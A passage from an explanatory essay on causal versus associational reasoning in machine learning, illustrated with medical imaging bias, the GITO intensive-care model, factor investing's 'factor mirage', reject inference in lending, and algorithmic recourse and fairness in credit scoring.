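*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) also considers how easily a network can distinguish the groups by their images. In the example with missed diagnoses, doctors labelled 300 of 400 X-rays of ill people as ill. A network that can't distinguish the groups will give each of these images a 75% chance of illness, while one that can will give 100% in group A and 50% in group B, repeating the doctors' bias. The primer cites a study in which AI recognised patients' race from medical images, so developers can't assume that leaving out group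 labels prevents a network from distinguishing the groups.

Some methods try to correct this bias by removing information about the group from the representation. That would help with the missed diagnoses, but it could discard useful information if one group really were healthier or if the disease looked different between groups. A developer therefore needs to know where the bias came from before choosing a method.

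Jones and colleagues recommend first identifying the cause of the bias, then deciding which causal paths are ethically acceptable, and only then choosing a correction and a way to measure it. Causal definitions of fairness try to make the second step precise. They also want people who build image collections to document how they chose and labelled the images. The procedure uses causal diagrams built on given variables, such as disease, group and label, while the image classifiers are ordinary predictors. In the example, an auditor could have several radiologists relabel a sample from group B to check whether the first doctors had missed anything.

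### GITO and the problem of over-balancing

Removing group information from a representation resembles the balancing methods described earlier, which try to make treated and untreated patients look alike. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, from May 2026, tests a new version of these methods on intensive-care records. The system, GITO, predicts how a patient's condition will develop under different treatments.

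GITO's developers use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to illustrate a problem they call **over-balancing**. In sepsis, doctors tend to give these drugs to the sickest patients, so blood pressure over the preceding hours differs between treated and untreated patients. Older balancing methods train the representation so that another network can't guess the treatment from it, and erasing the blood-pressure history is an effective way to do that. But the model needs that history to tell which patients require the drug. This over-balancing makes individual predictions worse and can also distort the drug's estimated effect through representation-induced confounding bias.

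GITO replaces the guessing network with a formula for how different the two groups are:

D = (average k within treated) + (average k within untreated) − 2 × (average k between groups)  
k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the representations of two patients, and σ sets the scale. The similarity k is close to 1 when the representations are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. If the treatment groups have the same distribution, D averages zero. At each training step, GITO draws 200 representations at random from each group and adds D to the training loss. The weight on D starts near zero and rises gradually, so the network can learn what predicts the outcome before balancing becomes strong.

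The developers argue that comparing small random samples is gentler than balancing everyone at once. Their mathematics gives reason to doubt this, because the average of D over random samples equals its value for the full groups. Changing the sample size from 50 to 500 also made almost no difference to the results. If GITO reduced D to zero, it would erase the same differences as the older methods. Its advantage may instead come from simpler and more stable training.

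GITO's balancing does seem to lose less information than the older form. On the Boston records, the older form reduced the R² for reconstructing blood oxygen by 0.09, and GITO's reduced it by 0.04. For heart rate, the losses were 0.09 and 0.06. However, a test on simulated tumours with very strong confounding suggests that GITO mostly avoids damage that balancing itself causes. The average prediction error was 4.15 with the older balancing, 3.26 with no balancing and 3.23 with GITO's version. This fits Melnychuk and colleagues' conclusion that balancing generally harms estimates of treatment effects.

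GITO's records cover 25,186 patients from a Boston hospital and 2,597 from Amsterdam, but some important tests used far fewer. The test of whether the model works across ethnic groups used 3,560 Boston patients of European descent for training and 119 Asian, 383 African-descent and 143 Latino patients for testing. With the best of three network designs, GITO's balancing reduced the error in blood-pressure predictions six hours ahead by 8–11% in these groups. It made no real difference for patients like those in the training data. The significance tests compare ten training runs, so they can't establish that another 119 Asian patients would give the same result.

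All of these tests on real patients compared predictions with what happened under the treatment each patient received. They can't show what would have happened under a different treatment, which a doctor choosing a vasopressor needs to know. GITO's predictions for other treatments rely on the assumption that the records contain every confounder.

### Help for clinicians

The developers also used GITO to predict which of 205 patients would need a breathing tube again within six hours of its removal. A model that used 12 hours of past measurements found about half of the patients who needed the tube again (a recall of 0.506). Adding GITO's forecast for the next six hours raised recall to 0.719. Because the first model had no forecast at all, the comparison doesn't show that GITO's balancing caused the improvement.

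The paper gives two counts of the patients who needed the tube again. The recall figures are consistent with 89 patients, or 43% of the total, with the number found rising from 45 to 64. But a breakdown of the results lists only 67 such patients, of whom GITO found 52, a recall of 0.776. By the first count, the improvement is 19 more patients found in one selected group, which is encouraging but needs confirmation elsewhere.

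In another experiment, people predicted the need for a new tube with and without GITO's help. The headline result is a 14.7-percentage-point gain in clinician accuracy, from 58.7% to 73.4%. The paper attributes this gain in some places to medical students, numbering either three or four, and elsewhere to three practising clinicians. A fuller account describes nine participants (three senior doctors, three junior doctors and three students) whose accuracy rose from 59.5% to 73.2%. Whichever description is right, very few people took part.

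Accuracy without help was also poor. If 43% of the patients needed a new tube, someone who always answered "no" would have been right 57% of the time. With GITO's help, people were still slightly less accurate than GITO alone, at 75.6%, partly because students sometimes overruled correct predictions.

Six of the nine participants judged all 205 cases without help and then judged the same cases again with GITO. Familiarity with the cases may therefore explain some of the improvement and some of the drop in time per batch from 206 minutes to 53. Participants saw GITO's prediction and its explanation together, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of understanding the model from that of copying its answer. A third condition that showed only the prediction would have tested this.

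GITO learns a representation that is causal in the sense of balancing, but its training doesn't tie any particular internal number to a particular cause. Its explanations come from a separate step, in which a standard method scores how much each measurement contributed to the prediction and a language model turns the scores and forecasts into a written rationale. The developers didn't check these texts against clinical guidelines, and they acknowledge that the texts may contain fabrications.

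For one patient with septic shock, the highest scores were 0.25 for breathing rate and 0.22 for heart rate. The language model gave vasopressors a preference of 40% and no treatment 30%. The patient's doctors chose not to increase vasopressors, and their patient's blood pressure recovered. The developers see this as support for GITO because its forecast without treatment had also shown a gradual recovery. But a doctor could easily mistake the language model's percentages for estimated effects of treatment. The score of 0.25 for breathing rate also does not mean that slowing the patient's breathing would raise their blood pressure.

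## Evidence from investment data

An investor who misjudges what makes shares rise will eventually see the losses, whereas a doctor may never find out that a model was wrong about a drug. Factor investing means buying shares with a trait said to earn a higher return, and usually betting against shares that lack it. Common traits, or factors, include a low price relative to the company's assets (value), a recent rise in price (momentum) and small size. Researchers typically estimate each factor's return with two rounds of regression. The first measures how strongly each share moves with each factor, and the second measures how much extra return goes with moving more strongly with a factor.

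Investors have put trillions of dollars into products built this way, with poor results. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) cites an index of classic US factors that has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 since 2007, even before costs. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility, and 0.17 is too low to distinguish from zero.

### The factor mirage

*Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, 2022) argues that nearly all factor research reports associations while ignoring the causal content of its own models. *Causality and Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) calls the result a **factor mirage**, a finding that passes the usual statistical tests but misrepresents which variables cause which.

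Leaving out a confounder can produce a mirage. If a company's debt affects both its value score and its returns, a model that omits debt will include some of debt's effect in its estimate of value's effect. Controlling for a collider, a variable that both the supposed cause and the outcome influence, can also produce a mirage. In CFA Institute's example, a researcher studying the returns on high-quality companies controls for return on equity, which is influenced by both a company's quality and its share performance. Correcting for the number of models tried doesn't prevent either error, because a researcher can choose the wrong controls on the first attempt.

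Suppose F is a company's score for some trait, R is its share's return in percentage points, and C is a rating that analysts publish afterwards:

R = 0.2F + e  
C = F + R + u

F, e and u are independent, each with variance 1. A regression of R on F alone correctly finds 0.2. Adding C as a control gives

R = −0.4F + 0.5C + error

The sign has flipped because, among companies with the same rating, those with a higher trait score tend to have had lower returns. Yet the second regression explains 52% of the variation in returns, compared with 4% for the first, and its coefficient of F looks more than twice as significant. A researcher who chooses controls by fit or significance will therefore choose the wrong model.

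Nobody can profit from the better fit, because the rating comes out after the return. Investors know only F when they buy, and if they rely on the coefficient of −0.4, they will bet against shares they should buy.

A careful backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, would catch this particular mistake. Betting against companies with high F would have lost money in the past too, and a simulation limited to the information available at the time of each trade couldn't use C. The mirage therefore seems to arise only when a backtest uses information too early or an investor relies on the regression without simulating the trades. The error here is to interpret an ordinary predictor as a cause.

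### Why extracted factors don't solve the problem

Some researchers look for missing confounders in the returns themselves. Principal component analysis, one of the simplest ways to learn a representation, replaces the returns of many shares with a few weighted sums that capture as much of their variation as possible. López de Prado and Zoonekynd criticize a 2021 method by Giglio and Xiu for assuming that the variables it extracts this way are confounders.

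The ratings example shows why the data can't confirm that assumption. C could instead have come first and affected both F and R, with each extra unit of F lowering R by 0.4. With suitable noise, this model would produce exactly the same variances and correlations, but C would be a confounder and −0.4 would be the right answer. Principal component analysis uses only variances and covariances, so it would extract the same components in both cases.

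An investor who called such a component a confounder would be misreading a learned representation that nobody had trained to be causal. López de Prado and Zoonekynd say their data confirm this danger, but the analysis they report adds named factors to regressions and doesn't examine extracted factors.

### The Barra risk models

Barra's risk models describe the shares in a country or region by factors such as size, growth and momentum. López de Prado and Zoonekynd applied the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, to the daily returns of these factors in 85 models. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of factors, then removes a link if the two are unrelated once some of the others are held fixed. The pattern of remaining links shows the direction of some of them. The researchers combined the resulting graphs, one per model, by keeping every link that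 appeared in at least a third of them.

In the combined graph, momentum, leverage and profitability are among the causes of growth, while earnings yield, book-to-price and dividend yield are among its effects. For one US model, the researchers then tried to explain the growth factor using the others. Adjusted R², the share of variation explained with a deduction for each extra variable, was about 7.8% with eight controls they considered legitimate and about 8.5% after they added the three effects.

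The model they consider wrong therefore fit the data slightly better. The figures measure how well other factors explain growth, not share returns. Three informative variables would improve the fit whether they were causes or effects, so the increase can't show which they are.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd also list cases in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient. Four of them are:

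| Market | Factor explained | Its cause | Collider added | Coefficient of the cause | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Earnings yield | Growth | Earnings quality | 0.0817 → −0.0280 | 0.0964 → 0.2316 |
| India | Liquidity | Residual volatility | Beta | 0.0824 → −0.0362 | 0.0070 → 0.0769 |
| Mexico | Growth | Leverage | Earnings quality | −0.0021 → 0.0032 | 0.0238 → 0.0242 |
| Emerging markets | Growth | Momentum | Book-to-price | 0.0003 → −0.0003 | 0.0006 → 0.0036 |

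In the Chilean model, an extra percentage point of return on the growth factor is associated with about 0.08 points more return on the earnings-yield factor. When earnings quality is added to the regression, the association becomes negative, at about 0.03 points less. Adjusted R² more than doubles, so a researcher guided by it would keep the second version and conclude that growth hurts earnings yield.

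Chile is one of the strongest cases. The full list has 26 rows but only 13 distinct cases, because each model appears in long-term and short-term versions with identical figures. These cases come from only 11 markets or regions. The list includes no standard errors, and a change from 0.0003 to −0.0003 could easily be noise. The researchers call the list partial and illustrative, and it doesn't show how often adding a collider left the sign unchanged.

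### Is the discovered graph correct?

The Chilean coefficient of 0.0817 is correct only if earnings quality is an effect of both growth and earnings yield. If earnings quality were a common cause of both, −0.0280 would be the better estimate, and removing earnings quality would create the bias that its removal was meant to prevent. This is plausible because Barra measures earnings quality by accruals, which include profits that a company has booked but not yet received in cash. Higher accruals raise reported earnings, so an arrow from earnings quality to earnings yield would be easy to defend.

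The rule for combining graphs adds to the doubt, because a link can count even if nearly two-thirds of the models lack it. The combined graph may not describe Chile at all.

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, agree with López de Prado that factor models are meant to estimate causal effects, but give reasons to distrust the PC algorithm on market data. The algorithm gives incorrect results when relationships change over time. For example, Pfizer's and Boeing's share prices were weakly correlated in 2019, much more strongly in 2020, and weakly again by 2023. The Covid-19 vaccine may have linked them temporarily by making people more confident about flying. A single causal graph for all five years would not show these changes.

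The algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause, but Dong and colleagues consider hidden ones to be everywhere in finance. If an unrecorded government policy moved four factors that had no effect on one another, the algorithm would link all four. Daily data can also obscure causes that act within minutes, although Dong and colleagues show that some simple processes can still be recovered from it.

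*Causal discovery algorithms in factor investing*, a thesis from Khalifa University, tested the PC algorithm and two alternatives on simulated returns with six factors and known causes. Each was 66.7% accurate. The thesis also found that one of the alternatives was the most robust on real factor data, but this result is harder to interpret because the true causes are unknown.

A more basic objection is that causal arrows between same-day returns may not make sense. Cohen (2025), in *Rethinking Beta*, examines the common belief that if a share has a beta of 1.2, a 1% rise in the market causes the share to rise by 1.2%. The market's return is a weighted average of the returns on its shares, including this one, so the market's return and the share's return would have to cause each other at the same moment. A causal reading requires using the previous period's market return or leaving the share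 out of the index, and even then it needs an explanation of how the market moves the share. Cohen thinks it more plausible that outside news moves both.

The Barra graph seems open to the same objection, since all its factor returns come from the same shares on the same day. Changing the growth factor's return from outside would mean moving share prices, which would directly change other factors' returns too. If the arrows are wrong, the error is in a causal model built on given variables. Cohen does support the warning about colliders, noting that volatility can respond to both the market and a share, so controlling for it may create a false link between them.

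### Other reasons why strategies disappoint

López de Prado and Zoonekynd work for the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a large investor, and promote their own remedy. *Correcting the Factor Mirage* (2024) sets out seven steps, including drawing a causal graph, using it to choose controls, and correcting for the number of models tried. *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* (2024), another of their papers, proves that wrong controls can cause systematic losses even if each factor's return is constant and its estimate has the right sign. The proof establishes a possible cause of the industry's poor results, but not how much of the shortfall that cause explains.

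Data mining is an older explanation. A researcher who tries enough strategies will find some that did well by luck, and the returns of those strategies will fall afterwards. Crowding could also lower returns, because investors who learn about a good strategy compete away its profits. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) compared the two explanations in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* by reconstructing 72 published factors. Among the factors that worked in the original data, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% after publication.

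The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in how far factors fell, with newer ones falling further. This fits both explanations, since researchers may have been mining data more heavily and investors copying factors faster. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few shares, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could exploit a factor added almost nothing. More than half of the variation remained unexplained. Wrong controls could account for some of it, but Falck and colleagues didn't measure them.

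Having a theory of why a factor works does not appear to make it last longer. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared about 200 published predictors with ones found by searching 29,000 accounting ratios for statistically significant results. It used accounts at least six months old, so later returns could not influence the predictors. After the original sample period, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for risk did no better than mined ones, and possibly worse.

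This is a problem for anyone who expects economic theory to protect investors, though a theory about risk is not the same as a carefully chosen set of controls. It also shows that associations found without causal reasoning can predict returns on new data. These associations have become less useful, however. If someone had searched data from 1963 to 1980 for accounting predictors, the strongest ones would have earned only about 40% as much since 2004 as they did in that earlier period.

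Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions had marketed with backtests. Their average volatility-adjusted return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. Most of the apparent skill disappeared when Liu compared the strategies with others of the same type. Much of the good record came from launching strategies after their type had done unusually well, and crowding had only a limited effect. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data.

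Automating the search for factors hasn't removed the problem. *FactorBench* (October 2026) tested automated methods of finding factors in five markets for large companies' shares. Strong early results didn't consistently hold up in later periods or after adjustment for exposures that investors already measure. The failure after adjustment looks like the effect of a missing confounder. A new factor may seem to earn money only because the shares it favors also have a familiar trait.

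The factor mirage is a real statistical danger, but its size is unknown because none of these four studies compared factors whose models control for a collider with factors whose models don't.

### When the market reacts to the model

In March 2026, CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* replied to López de Prado and Zoonekynd. It welcomed their call to ask why a model works, but argued that associations remain useful when investors can't observe the causes or have no time to model them. It recommended building well-understood mechanisms into the model, such as debt forcing investors to sell into a falling market.

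The reply also pointed out that markets are reflexive, meaning that people's beliefs and prices affect each other. Suppose a signal identifies shares that will rise from $100 to $104 over the next year. If many investors learn of it and buy at once, they may push the price to $103, leaving a gain of about 1% for later buyers. If the early gains attract more buyers, the price could reach $110, and the signal would look even better until those buyers wanted to sell, which could push the price back down.

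Acting on a prediction also changed the outcomes at the hospital that withheld radiotherapy. A causal model of a market would have to include the investors who use the model, with arrows from past prices to their purchases and from those purchases to later prices. Even a correct account of what moves a share's price could stop being profitable once others believed it, and convincing causal evidence would presumably attract more money than a weak correlation.

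López de Prado and Zoonekynd argue that strategies based on causes can stay profitable when the strength of a relationship shifts. That may be true when the economy causes the shift, but it's less reassuring if investors crowding into the strategy have removed its profit. Liu found weak effects from crowding, as did Falck and colleagues, which suggests that crowding isn't the main reason published or marketed strategies disappoint. But neither study could directly observe how much money followed each strategy, so both may have underestimated the effect.

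### Other approaches to causes in markets

Some economists avoid choosing controls. *Tradable Factor Risk Premia and Oracle Tests of Asset Pricing Models* (Trojani, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2026) defines a factor's reward through a portfolio that imitates the factor. This reward doesn't depend on which other factors are in the model, so adding a collider can't reverse its sign. The method gives investors a stable measure of what the factor pays, but it doesn't identify what causes the return.

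Others look for events that change demand for an asset from outside. In *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, Haddad, He and colleagues (2026) work out what such natural experiments can and can't reveal, and apply their framework to the US Federal Reserve's purchases of corporate bonds. For example, the purchases might raise the price of the chosen bonds by 3%, while investors who sold them buy similar bonds, which rise by 2%. Comparing the two groups would then show a difference of only 1%. The comparison can't recover the effect on the similar bonds, even though the change in demand came from outside.

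A few researchers have used discovered graphs to trade. *Causal network representations in factor investing* (2024) estimated a new network of links between S&P 500 shares every month, using data from December 1989 to December 2022. Grouping comparable companies by these networks often gave better risk-adjusted returns than grouping them by industry or correlation, though industry groups reduced volatility more. Changes in how densely the shares were linked also helped predict the overall market, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.55%. An R² that small can still be worth money to an investor, but it doesn't show that the graph's arrows are right, because a graph with wrong arrows can also improve a forecast.

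## Evidence from lending

A lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so a model trained on its records learns only from applicants who got a loan. Investors, by contrast, can look up how a share performed even if they didn't buy it.

Suppose that half of all applicants to an imaginary bank have a good reference from a landlord. Loan officers read these references but don't record them. They approve every high-income applicant, but approve low-income applicants only if they have a reference. If everyone got a loan, the default rates would be those in the first three columns:

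| | With a reference | Without a reference | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 5% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| High income | 5% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

In the bank's records, low-income borrowers default half as often as high-income ones, although low-income applicants are the riskier group. Approval is a collider because income and references both affect it. Every approved low-income applicant has a reference, compared with half of the approved high-income applicants, so a low income in these records indicates a good reference.

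If the bank replaced its officers with a model trained on these records, the model would predict a 5% default rate for all low-income applicants. The bank would lend to all of them, and 15% would default. The bank would be misreading an ordinary predictor as evidence that low income makes people safer borrowers. The model's forecasts would also be wrong once the bank used it on every applicant, whereas the asthma model's forecasts were right for patients under normal care.

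Recording the references would only partly solve the problem. Among applicants with a reference, both income groups default at 5%, so a model might assign income no effect and predict a 15% default rate for low-income applicants without a reference. Their true rate is 25%, which the bank has not observed because it has never lent to any of them.

If a bank's model wrongly predicts that borrowers will repay, the bank discovers the mistake when their loans go bad. But if the model wrongly predicts that a group will default and the bank rejects everyone in it, the mistake can last indefinitely, because the bank gets no repayment data from that group that could reveal it. People with little credit history are especially exposed, since lenders have approved few people like them.

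### Measuring and correcting the bias

A lender can measure this bias by approving some applicants at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of them fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted through its usual process. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. Assuming a 30% acceptance rate, these figures imply that about 78% of the rejected applicants would have fallen behind and 22% would have repaid.

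Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several ways of correcting for rejected applicants (reject inference). The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20–40% of applicants the model ranked safest.

| Method | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Train on accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treat all rejected applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
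| Learn a representation that reduces the bias | 0.730 | 30.6% |
| Model approval and repayment together (Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The self-learning method predicts outcomes for rejected applicants and adds only its most confident predictions to the training data, including more predicted defaulters than predicted payers. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, this would avoid about 18 bad loans per 1,000, which supports Kozodoi and colleagues' view that the potential gains are modest.

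The learned representation came from an autoencoder designed to make accepted applicants look more like all applicants, much as balancing makes treated and untreated patients look more alike. It performed worse than no correction. With 2,409 features per application, the network couldn't reconstruct the data well even after much tuning, so the poor result was due to the learned representation. Kozodoi and colleagues also warn that transformed features make a scoring model harder to understand, while regulators expect lenders to use comprehensible models.

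The Heckman method allows a hidden factor, such as the unrecorded references, to affect both approval and repayment. In simulations it beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scoring model's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which may explain why the method helped little there.

Testing a model on accepted customers was a bigger problem than training on them, and gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes at random many times, using a prior estimate of each rejected applicant's risk, and averaged the results. This reduced the error to about 0.01, and they estimate that using the method to set acceptance rates would raise profits by about 8%. But the method depends on the prior estimates. If the imaginary bank took them from the model that predicts 5% for every low-income applicant, it would repeat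 that model's mistake.

### Why a lender's records may not be enough

Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference works. *Reject Inference* (2025) notes that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, suggests that reject inference may fail because the data often can't identify the correction.

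One way to find the correction is to use a **shadow variable**, which predicts repayment but had no influence on approval. Write V for this variable, R for approval, Y for repayment and X for the other recorded details. The requirement is

V ⊥ R, given (Y, X)

At the imaginary bank, V might be a habit that the loan officers never saw, such as always topping up a prepaid phone in time. Suppose that 80% of low-income borrowers who repay have this habit, compared with 40% of those who default. If the requirement holds, the same shares apply to rejected applicants. The bank finds that 70% of rejected low-income applicants have the habit, so their default rate d must satisfy

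80 − 40d = 70

which gives d = 0.25, the correct 25%. But if the shares were 60% and 59%, a default rate of 25% would mean that 59.75% of rejected applicants had the habit, and a rate of 15% would mean 59.85%. The bank would need an enormous number of applications to tell these apart.

Bücker found this weakness in a 2013 study he co-authored. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because that variable had the least significant effect on approval. When Bücker tested how well it predicted repayment, the test statistic was 0.33, against a usual standard of 10. The study had estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for good payers than for defaulters. Bücker's rough 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

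None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment well enough, but it was also among the strongest influences on approval. Bücker found the same problem in more than 1.8 million applications to the US company Lending Club, where the credit score affected approval about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

Bücker proves that this follows from how lenders build scorecards. A lender that builds its scorecard to predict default will include any variable that improves the prediction, and every variable in the scorecard affects approval. A shadow variable can still exist if it predicts default in a way the scorecard can't represent, for example if both very low and very high values are risky but the scorecard only fits straight lines. It can also exist if the lender built its scorecard for a different outcome or population.

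Bücker also ran a sensitivity analysis on nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among the German bank's existing customers. He assumed that good payers could be up to 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as defaulters with the same recorded details. Under that assumption, only one coefficient, for the lowest class of credit bureau score, was clearly positive or negative at the 95% confidence level.

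*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) used a similar method on 372,346 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to loans. Some applicants may have turned down the bank's offer because they had a better one elsewhere that the bank couldn't see. The researchers assumed that people without loans could be up to twice as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded details, and scored applicants by the highest risk possible under that assumption. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change 10.1% of its decisions. The result shows how much the hidden selection could matter, but it doesn't establish which score is right.

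Both limits would be too tight for the imaginary bank. Its officers approve 56% of the low-income applicants who would repay and 17% of those who would default, a ratio of 3.4. Rejected low-income applicants would default five times as often as approved ones.

### Advice for rejected applicants

Lenders can explain a rejection by listing the features that lowered the applicant's score most. The applicant can learn from this list why the lender said no, but not how to get the loan in the future. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) treats these as separate questions.

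Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 90, where amounts are in thousands of euros and

Score = 2 × income + 5 × savings − 3 × card debt

A woman earns €30,000, has savings of €6,000 and owes €5,000 on a credit card. Her score is 60 + 30 − 15 = 75. The lender truthfully tells her that the card debt lowered her score by 15 points, exactly the number she still needs for approval. She pays it off from her savings and applies again, but her score falls to 60 + 5 − 0 = 65.

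The list described the model correctly, but she assumed that an ordinary predictor would tell her what would happen if she acted on it. Paying the debt also reduced her savings, which the model weights more heavily. Financially, she is no worse off, and she has stopped paying interest on the card.

**Causal recourse** treats advice as an intervention and calculates how following it would change everything else the lender will see. Suppose this woman would save €200 of every extra €1,000 she earned. If her income rose to €35,000, her savings would rise to €7,000, and even with the card debt her score would be 70 + 35 − 15 = 90. If the calculation changed only her income and left her savings fixed, it would suggest that she needed €37,500.

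If the lender's causal graph is wrong, its advice can fail. Suppose childcare would take all of an applicant's extra earnings, so that income has no effect on her savings. She follows the lender's advice and raises her income to €35,000, but she scores 85 and the lender rejects her again. The error here is in a causal model built on given variables. If the lender had instead overlooked a real effect of income on savings, it would have told her to earn €2,500 more than necessary, a smaller but still significant harm.

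Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, even with a correct graph, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. Suppose half of the applicants like this woman save €200 of each extra €1,000 they earn and the other half save nothing. On average they save €100, so the lender might advise them all to earn €6,000 more. The savers would score 93, but the others would score 87 and be turned down again.

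Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to find actions that will probably work. One averages over many plausible sets of equations, assuming additive, normally distributed noise. The other assumes nothing about the equations and estimates the action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. In tests, both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored this uncertainty. However, reliable advice can require some applicants to do more than they need to. In the example, the lender would have to advise everyone to earn €7,500 more to be sure the advice worked for all of them, which is €2,500 more than the savers need.

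### Improving a score without improving solvency

People who follow advice on how to get a loan can also be approved without becoming any more likely to repay it. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that assess people with little credit history from their rent, bank transactions or online shopping habits. A steady income helps people repay, but a shopping habit may only be a sign of something else that helps them repay.

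Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a shopping habit and 5% of them default, while 15% of borrowers without it default. A lender tells rejected applicants that the habit would raise their scores, and 500 of them adopt it without changing anything else. If they still default at 15%, the group with the habit now has 50 + 75 = 125 defaults among 1,500 people, or 8.3%. When the lender retrains its model, the habit will count for less, and people who adopted it may no longer qualify. Some of the 500 will have taken on loans they can't repay.

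The woman who paid off her card had the reverse problem, because her score fell although her finances were no worse. Good advice therefore has to both help the applicant repay and raise the score, which requires knowing what causes repayment as well as how the model works. A lender that learns only from approved loans may not know what causes repayment. The imaginary bank's records, for example, would suggest that earning less makes people safer borrowers.

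### Unequal approvals and prices

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The models didn't use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, but they still approved people from a group marginalised by ethnicity and economic status at a lower rate than everyone else.

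| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

A ratio of 0.67 would mean, for example, approving 40% of the group and 60% of other applicants. Logistic regression is the easiest of these models to read, but that didn't prevent the gap.

Alcarva then tried reweighing, which typically gives more weight in training to combinations that are rarer than expected, such as members of the disadvantaged group who repaid. This raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't predict group membership, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The study is good evidence that leaving out sensitive attributes doesn't make approvals equal, and that a lender can narrow the gap with little loss of predictive performance.

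The ratio can't show why the gap exists. Members of the group may have lower incomes and actually default more often, or the model may overstate their risk by using a proxy such as postcode. Past approvals may also have distorted the repayment records, as at the imaginary bank. As with the X-ray labels, these causes could produce the same gap but need different remedies. Reweighing would raise the ratio in every case without revealing the cause.

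Alcarva also reports that, among people who repaid, the logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group. This gap is more troubling than the overall ratio because it concerns good borrowers. But it doesn't identify the cause, since a model can reject good borrowers simply because it has less information about them. The models are ordinary predictors, so neither figure can be read as the effect of ethnicity on approval.

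ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination. It says that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it that also requires a judgement about values and context. Part of that judgement is deciding which causal paths from ethnicity to a decision are acceptable, which is the question counterfactual fairness addresses.

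A lender that checks fairness only among its borrowers will miss people whom it wrongly rejected. In Australian lending data, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) found that disadvantaged regions supplied 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans. It therefore assessed models on all applicants as well as on funded ones.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, looked at prices instead of approvals. If a lender's interest rates accurately reflect risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. The researchers examined 79,251 personal loans from a large US online platform, with access to all the variables the lender used to estimate risk.

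Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than other borrowers, and women paid more. The platform's model used neither race nor gender. Coots and colleagues couldn't see its risk scores, so they trained a similar model on the same variables. Their model underestimated default risk among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women.

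Adding race and gender corrected these errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked overall accuracy would hardly have noticed the errors. The correction would have lowered approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5. US law forbids lenders from using race or gender this way.

The study doesn't establish what caused the errors. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers may differ in whether friends and family can help them through a difficult period, a factor the lender doesn't record. Race would then be a proxy for that missing variable, as it was in the kidney equations. The researchers also had to estimate race and gender from names and addresses. And because the test uses only funded loans, it would miss a lender that rejected Black applicants at random but charged fair prices to those it approved.

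### What the law requires lenders to explain

A faithful explanation accurately describes how a model reached its decision, while a causal one describes what would happen if the applicant changed something in their life. The main legal duties on lenders require faithful explanations.

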